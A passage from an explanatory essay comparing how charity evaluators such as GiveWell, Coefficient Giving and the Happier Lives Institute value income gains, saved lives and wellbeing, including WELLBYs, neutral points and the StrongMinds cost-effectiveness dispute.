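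In January 2026 The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, released three evaluations of Kudymowa and Hu's review. The review had recommended raising the rate from 4.0% to 4.3% if GiveWell keeps its two values of η, mainly because Kudymowa and Hu expect faster income growth. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1* (2026) supports the change but notes enormous uncertainty about the inputs. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2* (2026) considers the change unimportant, because the right rates for different regions probably differ by at least that much. At η = 1.59, half a percentage point of extra growth would cause a difference that large. But lowering η from 1.59 to 1 would lower the rate by two points, which is too much to dismiss on the same grounds.

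Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report disagreement about how to treat the curvature of utility. They also highlight the criticism that GiveWell applies its 4% discount rate to percentage gains in income, which is equivalent to more than 7% on gains in dollars because a given percentage is worth more dollars each year as incomes grow. GiveWell's rate is therefore closer than it looks to the 9% to 12% used by the development banks in Kudymowa and Hu's sample.

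### What poor households buy

Ligon and Woolley (2022), in *GiveWell’s Moral Weights Underweight the Value of Transfers to the Poor*, object to every curve in the family, whatever its η, because each makes welfare depend only on a household's total spending, adjusted for prices. That measure would be enough only if rich and poor households facing the same prices divided their budgets in the same proportions, but the share spent on food falls as households get richer, a pattern known as Engel's law. A rise in food prices therefore hurts poor households more than a general price index suggests, and extra money helps them more when food is expensive.

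Ligon and Woolley, of the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on data from an early trial of GiveDirectly's transfers in Kenya, which recorded about 40 kinds of spending. They found that spending on mobile phone airtime was about twice as sensitive to income as spending on root vegetables. They used such patterns to estimate each household's marginal utility, assuming that people divide their money so that the last shilling spent on each item benefits them equally. A household that buys root vegetables but hardly any airtime probably needs money more than one that buys plenty of both.

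By this measure, the transfers reduced the logarithm of marginal utility by about 0.47. The original study found that they raised total consumption by about 18%. Under log utility, marginal utility is 1/c, so the two figures should be nearly the same. Ligon and Woolley conclude that cash is worth 2.6 times as much as GiveWell thought, or 0.009 units per dollar instead of 0.0034. A program rated 10 times as good as cash would then fall to 3.8 times if it does not raise the consumption of very poor people.

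There is strong evidence that one total cannot describe these households' welfare, but the figure of 2.6 is much less certain. Purchases show which goods a household prefers, but not how much welfare it gets from them. Ligon and Woolley acknowledge in a footnote that they chose the simplest of the measures of marginal utility that would fit the same purchases. A different measure could give a different multiple.

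Their formula also uses the fall in the logarithm of marginal utility instead of the gain in utility. In GiveWell's family of curves, the two are equal only at η = 1. At η = 2, doubling someone's income cuts their marginal utility to a quarter. The formula would count that as two doublings for both a millionaire and a villager, although at η = 2 the villager gains far more utility.

Multiplying the value of cash by 2.6 could also count some of poor people's need for it twice. When IDinsight asked poor Kenyans and Ghanaians to choose between cash transfers and saving lives, the respondents presumably already considered how much people like them need cash. Ligon and Woolley say that their results affect the survey's interpretation but do not contradict it.

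GiveWell gave the paper an honourable mention and $5,000 in a 2022 contest for criticism of its models. When it announced the results, GiveWell said it did not agree with every critique in the winning entries, and it discussed only the two first-place entries in detail. GiveWell still measures income gains in doublings.

### The value of a year of life

Logarithmic utility also implies that richer people would trade more years of their income for an extra year of life. Suppose a year of life at income c has utility k + ln(c), where k is the part that does not depend on money. Dividing by the marginal utility of income, 1/c, gives the year's value in dollars, c × (k + ln(c)), which equals k + ln(c) years of income. Whatever k is, this value is higher by ln(100), or about 4.6, years of income for someone on $50,000 than for someone on $500.

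Coefficient Giving values a year of healthy life at two log units for poor people. On a logarithmic curve, a year of life should then be worth 6.6 years of income to someone on $50,000, but studies in rich countries find 2.5 to 4. Starting from the rich-country estimates gives a worse result. If a year of life is worth 4 years of income at $50,000, the curve implies that it is worth −0.6 years of income at $500 and that life is not worth living below about $900 a year. People on about $300 a year in IDinsight's 2019 survey clearly did not see their lives that way, since they valued a year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income.

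If a year of life is worth two years of income at an income of $500, an η of about 0.6 to 0.8 produces the 2.5 to 4 years of income found in rich countries, while an η of 1.5 implies 38 years. This test therefore points to an η below 1, but most of the direct estimates are above 1.

The conflict nearly disappears if a year of life is equally good for everyone, whatever their income. The value of a year of life, measured in years of income, is then proportional to c^(η−1). If that value is 2 for the poor, an η of 1.05 to 1.15 is enough to make it 2.5 to 4 for the rich, and an η of 1.5 would make it 20. Funders who want to value all lives equally may like this assumption, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a higher income makes each year of life better.

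Nico and Karthik disagreed about what a higher η would mean for health programs. Suppose people at every income would give up two years' income for a year of life, and that η is 1.5. A year of life is then worth a tenth as much welfare for someone on $50,000 as for someone on $500. Nico would accept a result like this and put more weight on health in poorer places. Karthik considers the assumptions inconsistent, because people who get so little from extra money should be willing to give up more of it to stay alive. He also suspects that funders settled on η = 1 because it fits the weights they already wanted to give to health and means they don't have to measure incomes.

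Open Philanthropy discussed the problem in an appendix to its 2021 update and left it unresolved. Most reviews find that the dollar value people place on their lives rises faster than income. Open Philanthropy considers elasticities from 0.9 to 1.3 compatible with the studies in poorer countries. An elasticity of 1.2 means that the value rises by 12% when income rises by 10%. With an elasticity of 1.1, the American figure of 4 years of income becomes about 2.5 at the global poverty line. The logarithm requires a rise from 2 years of income to 6.6, which takes an average elasticity of about 1.26. That is within the range, so the studies in poorer countries do not rule out the logarithm, but the logarithm does not match the better-measured values in rich countries.

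The appendix also considers whether, if money makes life better and extending a better life does more good, it is more valuable to extend a rich person's life. Open Philanthropy calls this reasoning deeply concerning, but says that in practice the much lower cost of saving lives in poor countries outweighs it. It decided it did not need to settle the question because the expected harm from being wrong was low. However, a grant that only saves American lives looks three times as good at the top of the range it tests for rich countries as at the bottom.

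## Checking the results against reported wellbeing

A funder could ask people how their lives are going instead of inferring their welfare from their incomes. Michael Plant, the philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, has argued for this since about 2017. In *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy’s Cause Prioritisation Framework* (2022), he objected that Open Philanthropy had assigned values to income and health without deciding what wellbeing is.

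Income and health are good because they improve people's lives, so Plant thinks we need an account of what makes a life go well to set an exchange rate between the two. Philosophers offer three main accounts. Hedonists say wellbeing is happiness, desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, and objective list theorists say it includes goods such as knowledge and love.

Open Philanthropy supports logarithmic utility with life satisfaction surveys, but the dollar value it puts on a year of life relies heavily on how people trade money against the risk of death. These two kinds of evidence fit different accounts of wellbeing. Plant argues that such trade-offs matter only if wellbeing consists in getting what we want, and that many who hold that theory disregard ill-informed desires. In IDinsight's 2019 survey, only about 34% of respondents could say whether a risk of 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000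 is larger. People are also bad at predicting what will make them happy. Plant suspects that donors therefore give too much weight to visible hardship, such as poverty, and too little to depression and chronic pain.

Alexander Berger replied that Open Philanthropy worries less about consistency than philosophers do, and more about whether a criticism would change its grants. He expected Plant's criticisms to favour work it already funded, such as saving children's lives. Plant is right that the evidence is a mixture, but this matters in practice only if a more consistent method would rank grants differently. The Institute has spent several years trying to show that it would.

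### From survey answers to WELLBYs

The Institute's unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. One WELLBY is a rise of one point on a 0 to 10 scale, usually of life satisfaction, for one person for one year. Someone who falls from 7 to 6.5 for two years loses one WELLBY.

For cash transfers, the Institute starts with randomised trials that compare the wellbeing of people who did and did not receive money. Its meta-analysis of 45 studies found small but lasting gains. Happier Lives Institute (2022) also estimated that each other member of the household gains 86% as much as the recipient. If a recipient's score rises by 0.4 points and the gain fades evenly to nothing over ten years, the recipient gains 2 WELLBYs, and a household with four relatives gains 8.9 in total. More than three quarters of that total goes to the relatives, so an error in the 86% estimate would change it substantially.

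Most therapy trials use depression questionnaires, so researchers must first express the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary, and then convert them into points on the 0 to 10 scale. The Happier Lives Institute found an average initial effect of 0.70 standard deviations and cut it to 0.46 because journals are more likely to publish favourable results. It then estimated how fast the benefit fades, added the effect on the household and took account of the charity's own data.

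The Happier Lives Institute's *Charity evaluations* page gives these results:

| Program | WELLBYs per person treated | Cost per person | WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveDirectly: $1,000 in cash | 9.2 | $1,221 | 7.6 |
| StrongMinds: group therapy, mainly in Uganda and Zambia | 1.8 | $45 | 40 |
| Friendship Bench: individual therapy in Zimbabwe | 0.8 | $16.50 | 49 |
| Pure Earth: less lead in Ghanaian cosmetics | 0.025 | $0.23 | 105 |

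The Institute trusts the Pure Earth figure less than the two therapy figures. StrongMinds treats only people with depression, while GiveDirectly pays poor people whether or not they are depressed, so the table does not show that a typical poor person would gain more from therapy than from cash. A commenter on the 2022 recommendation pointed to a 2020 trial in Kenya that compared therapy and cash directly, in which cash did better.

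The gaps are much larger when rich countries are included. The Happier Lives Institute's *Living Review of WELLBY Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2026) covers 24 charities, whose cost per WELLBY ranges from $9.49 to $8,691. The review leaves out charities that mainly save lives, because their value depends on unsettled philosophical questions.

### What a saved life is worth

To value a saved life in WELLBYs, an analyst needs a neutral point, the level of satisfaction at which living is neither good nor bad for the person. The value is the years gained multiplied by average satisfaction minus the neutral point. Forty years at a satisfaction of 5 are worth 200 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, 120 if it is 2, and nothing if it is 5.

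The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026) lists estimates of the neutral point from 0.56 to 6.05. The lowest comes from IDinsight, which asked 70 people in Ghana and Kenya when life becomes worse than dying. The highest comes from about 100 people, probably British, who gave the minimum level of wellbeing at which they would accept another year of life. A survey of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and Britain gave estimates of about 2.4 and 2.5.

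These differences matter most for the people the funders help. The Kenyans in IDinsight's 2019 survey rated their lives at 2.3 on average. Another year of such a life is worth 1.7 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0.56, but counts as a slight harm if the neutral point is 2.5. Berger called a neutral point of 5 "somewhere between unreasonable and unconscionable" and said Open Philanthropy was comfortable assuming that saving a life is almost always good.

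Open Philanthropy estimated that doubling a poor person's life satisfaction takes a 64-fold rise in income, and it used this estimate to value a year of life. It reasoned that doubling someone's satisfaction for a year adds as much as an extra year of life at the original level. A 64-fold rise in income is ln(64), or 4.2 log units, so a year of life is worth about four log units.

This works only if the neutral point is 0. Plant reads the doubling as a rise from 4 points to 8, which is 0.96 points per log unit. If the neutral point is 2, a year at a satisfaction of 4 is worth only 2 points, or 2.1 log units. The result also depends on how strongly satisfaction rises with income. In rich countries, according to the Happier Lives Institute, a doubling of income goes with a rise of about 0.2 points, or 0.29 per log unit. The table shows the value of a year of life at a satisfaction of 4, in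 log units, for both slopes:

| Neutral point | 0.96 points per log unit | 0.29 points per log unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 2.5 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −3.5 |

Coefficient Giving's figure of two log units and GiveWell's 1.6 are consistent with the steeper slope if the neutral point is 2 to 2.5. With the flatter slope, they are consistent only if the neutral point is about 3.5, and if it is lower, both funders undervalue life relative to income.

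Analysts must also decide how bad death is at different ages. In 2020 the Happier Lives Institute estimated how many doublings of consumption are as valuable as averting the death of a child under five. It used trials of GiveDirectly's transfers in Kenya to value a doubling, and it counted the family's grief as well as the child's loss. The estimate was 154 under deprivationism, the view that death is bad because of the future wellbeing the person loses. It was 33 under the time-relative interest account, which gives that loss less weight when someone has only a weak psychological connection to their future self, as a small child does. GiveWell was using a value of 100 at the time.

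Assumptions about the value of saving lives can reverse a recommendation. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute compared StrongMinds with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. The nets were 1.3 times as cost-effective as StrongMinds on the assumptions most favourable to saving lives, but StrongMinds was 12 times as cost-effective as the nets on the least favourable. The Institute added the foundation as a second top charity in 2023.

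### How much income matters

Researchers who study life satisfaction also usually use the logarithm of income, so the shape of the curve is hardly in dispute. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) uses it with data from over 150 countries. The disagreement is about how much income matters compared with other things.

In rich countries, depression is associated with a loss of 1.3 points of life satisfaction and unemployment with a loss of 0.5. If a doubling of income adds 0.2 points, a year of depression is as bad as losing 6.5 doublings. GiveWell values a full year of healthy life at 2.3 doublings, so under its method a year of depression can be no worse than that. The survey figures are only associations, but they would have to overstate the harm of depression relative to the benefit of income almost threefold for the two methods to agree.

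Part of the difference arises because the severity weights in DALYs come from members of the public, who compare conditions that most of them have never had. Samuel Dupret of the Institute compared those weights with the life satisfaction of Europeans who had one of 16 conditions (The Unjournal, *Workshop Summary*, 2026). Depression and anxiety lowered satisfaction much more than physical conditions with similar weights.

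Income itself may affect wellbeing less than surveys suggest. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* cites the Institute's finding that doubling someone's income with a cash transfer raises their wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations. To support the logarithm, Open Philanthropy cited a comparison between people, in which having twice the income was associated with wellbeing 0.24 standard deviations higher.

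### The dispute over StrongMinds

GiveWell has tried the Institute's method and reached a different conclusion. In 2023 it estimated that StrongMinds was about 25% as cost-effective as the programs GiveWell would otherwise fund, even when measured in WELLBYs. GiveWell said it had little evidence for several of its adjustments and that a wide range of results was possible. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, later said the two organisations interpreted the same data differently.

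According to McGuire, a researcher at the Happier Lives Institute, GiveWell credited each course of therapy with 1.8 WELLBYs, or 17 per $1,000, while the Institute credited it with 10.5, or 62 per $1,000. An update to the Institute's *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) lowers its estimates to 1.8 per course, the same as GiveWell's, and 40 per $1,000. The results per $1,000 still differ because therapy has become cheaper. GiveWell's figures imply a cost of about $106 per person, and the Institute now uses $45.

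This could change GiveWell's verdict. GiveWell previously estimated StrongMinds at 2.3 times cash. At $45 per person, it would be about 5.4 times cash, just under the 6x bar GiveWell had adopted by May 2026. Happier Lives Institute (2025) reports that the cost fell to $23 in 2024, which would put StrongMinds well above the bar if the therapy works as well as before. StrongMinds now relies entirely on partners to deliver the therapy, including health workers, teachers and former clients. The Institute calls the lack of a relevant randomised trial a core uncertainty, and StrongMinds is raising money for one.

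Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) explains why the organisation, which advises donors, does not yet rely on the Institute's recommendations. Friendship Bench's clients attend few sessions, and the charity's own data suggest much smaller effects than the trials do. When Giving What We Can applied the Institute's newer assumptions to its old model of bednets, the nets scored about the same as the therapy charities.

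Much of that gain for bednets comes from benefits to survivors, such as higher earnings in adulthood. The Happier Lives Institute replied that nobody has published direct evidence on how malaria in early childhood affects later wellbeing. In a comment on Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), it also doubted that 1% more income for 40 years does as much for wellbeing as 40% more for one year. The two are nearly equal on a logarithmic scale, at 0.40 and 0.34 log units. If small, steady gains do less good than the logarithmic scale implies, the funders' units overstate the value of many health programs.

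### Can funders trust the answers?

People may tell surveyors what they think the surveyors want to hear. A commenter who had worked in Ugandan healthcare for ten years told the Happier Lives Institute that people there give low ratings before a project and high ratings afterwards, hoping for more help. Some had praised a useless farming course and later laughed about it. The Institute replied that it knew of only one study that had measured this effect, and that study found it to be about zero.

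*StrongMinds should not be a top rated charity yet* quotes the charity's conclusion that respondents' desire to please had inflated its early recovery rates by about ten percentage points. The staff who ran the therapy had also asked the questions, so StrongMinds switched to outside interviewers. GiveWell reduced its estimate of therapy's effect by 20% for this reason, though Hassenfeld was unsure of the size of the adjustment. That cut would leave StrongMinds at 32 WELLBYs per $1,000, more than four times the figure for cash. Bias of this kind could easily move StrongMinds across GiveWell's bar, but it would have to be far larger to make cash the better choice.

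People also use the scale differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and colleagues correct for this by asking respondents to rate short stories about a life as if it were their own. Someone who gives every story a high mark probably rates their own life generously too. The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of their own height and weight. After correction, the correlation between the ratings and the true measurements rose from 0.49 to 0.60 for height and from 0.23 to 0.51 for weight.

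The correction can change how much income it would take to make up for a year's unemployment. Heffetz told the March workshop that this amount could change by a factor of five, and Kimball said it had risen fivefold. In the results Benjamin presented there, however, it fell from 1.6 log units to 1.2, or from about $CG 80,000 to $CG 61,000. On a scale of 0 to 100, the loss from unemployment grew from 5.8 points to 7.2, but the gain from a log unit of income grew proportionally more, from 3.7 to 5.9. The fivefold figure presumably comes from a different version of the analysis.

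A randomised trial removes much of this problem, because generous and harsh raters are about equally common in both groups. But therapy might change how people use the scale as well as how they feel. Caspar Kaiser, a wellbeing researcher at the University of Warwick who also chairs the Institute's board, told the workshop that nobody knows whether this happens. He suggested adding at least two of these stories to future trials.

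Kaiser also argued that doublings and DALYs face much the same doubts, which people overlook because those measures are older. Funders who count doublings assume that each one is worth the same at every income, much as users of WELLBYs assume that every step on the scale is equal. These funders must also decide what a year of life is worth and whether income captures what matters. This weakens the case for treating the older measures as the safe default, but it doesn't make survey answers more accurate.

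### Putting a price on a WELLBY

Peter Hickman told the workshop that Coefficient Giving had no standard value for a WELLBY and was open to calling this a "blind spot". His main worry was that people might report feeling better to please researchers. He also thought that the main question in choosing between work that raises wellbeing and work that saves lives was probably how bad death is.

Founders Pledge already converts WELLBYs into doublings of income, and then into lives saved and DALYs. Matt Lerner, who leads its research, said its estimates differed from the Institute's by a factor of two to five at most. The British government converts WELLBYs into money, and its *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY. If a doubling of income adds only 0.2 points, people on £30,000 would together need about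 £104,000 of extra income to gain one WELLBY.

Coefficient Giving's choice of price could decide whether it funds therapy. The figures above suggest three possible prices:

| Basis for the price | Value of one WELLBY | Return on StrongMinds |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in cash gives 7.55 WELLBYs or three doublings | $CG 14,000 | 550x |
| Satisfaction rises from 4 to 8 when income rises 64-fold | $CG 52,000 | 2,100x |
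| Satisfaction rises by 0.2 points per doubling | $CG 173,000 | 6,900x |

Coefficient Giving's bar has been 1,000x since July 2026, so therapy is below the bar at the first price and above it at the other two. The first price is low because the Institute estimates that cash produces 7.55 WELLBYs, far more than the 0.6 that the income surveys would imply for three doublings at 0.2 points each. The Institute's total depends on the benefits of cash lasting for years and reaching the recipient's relatives. If it has overestimated either the duration or the spread to relatives for cash but not for therapy, the first price is too low and therapy's true multiple is higher than 550x.
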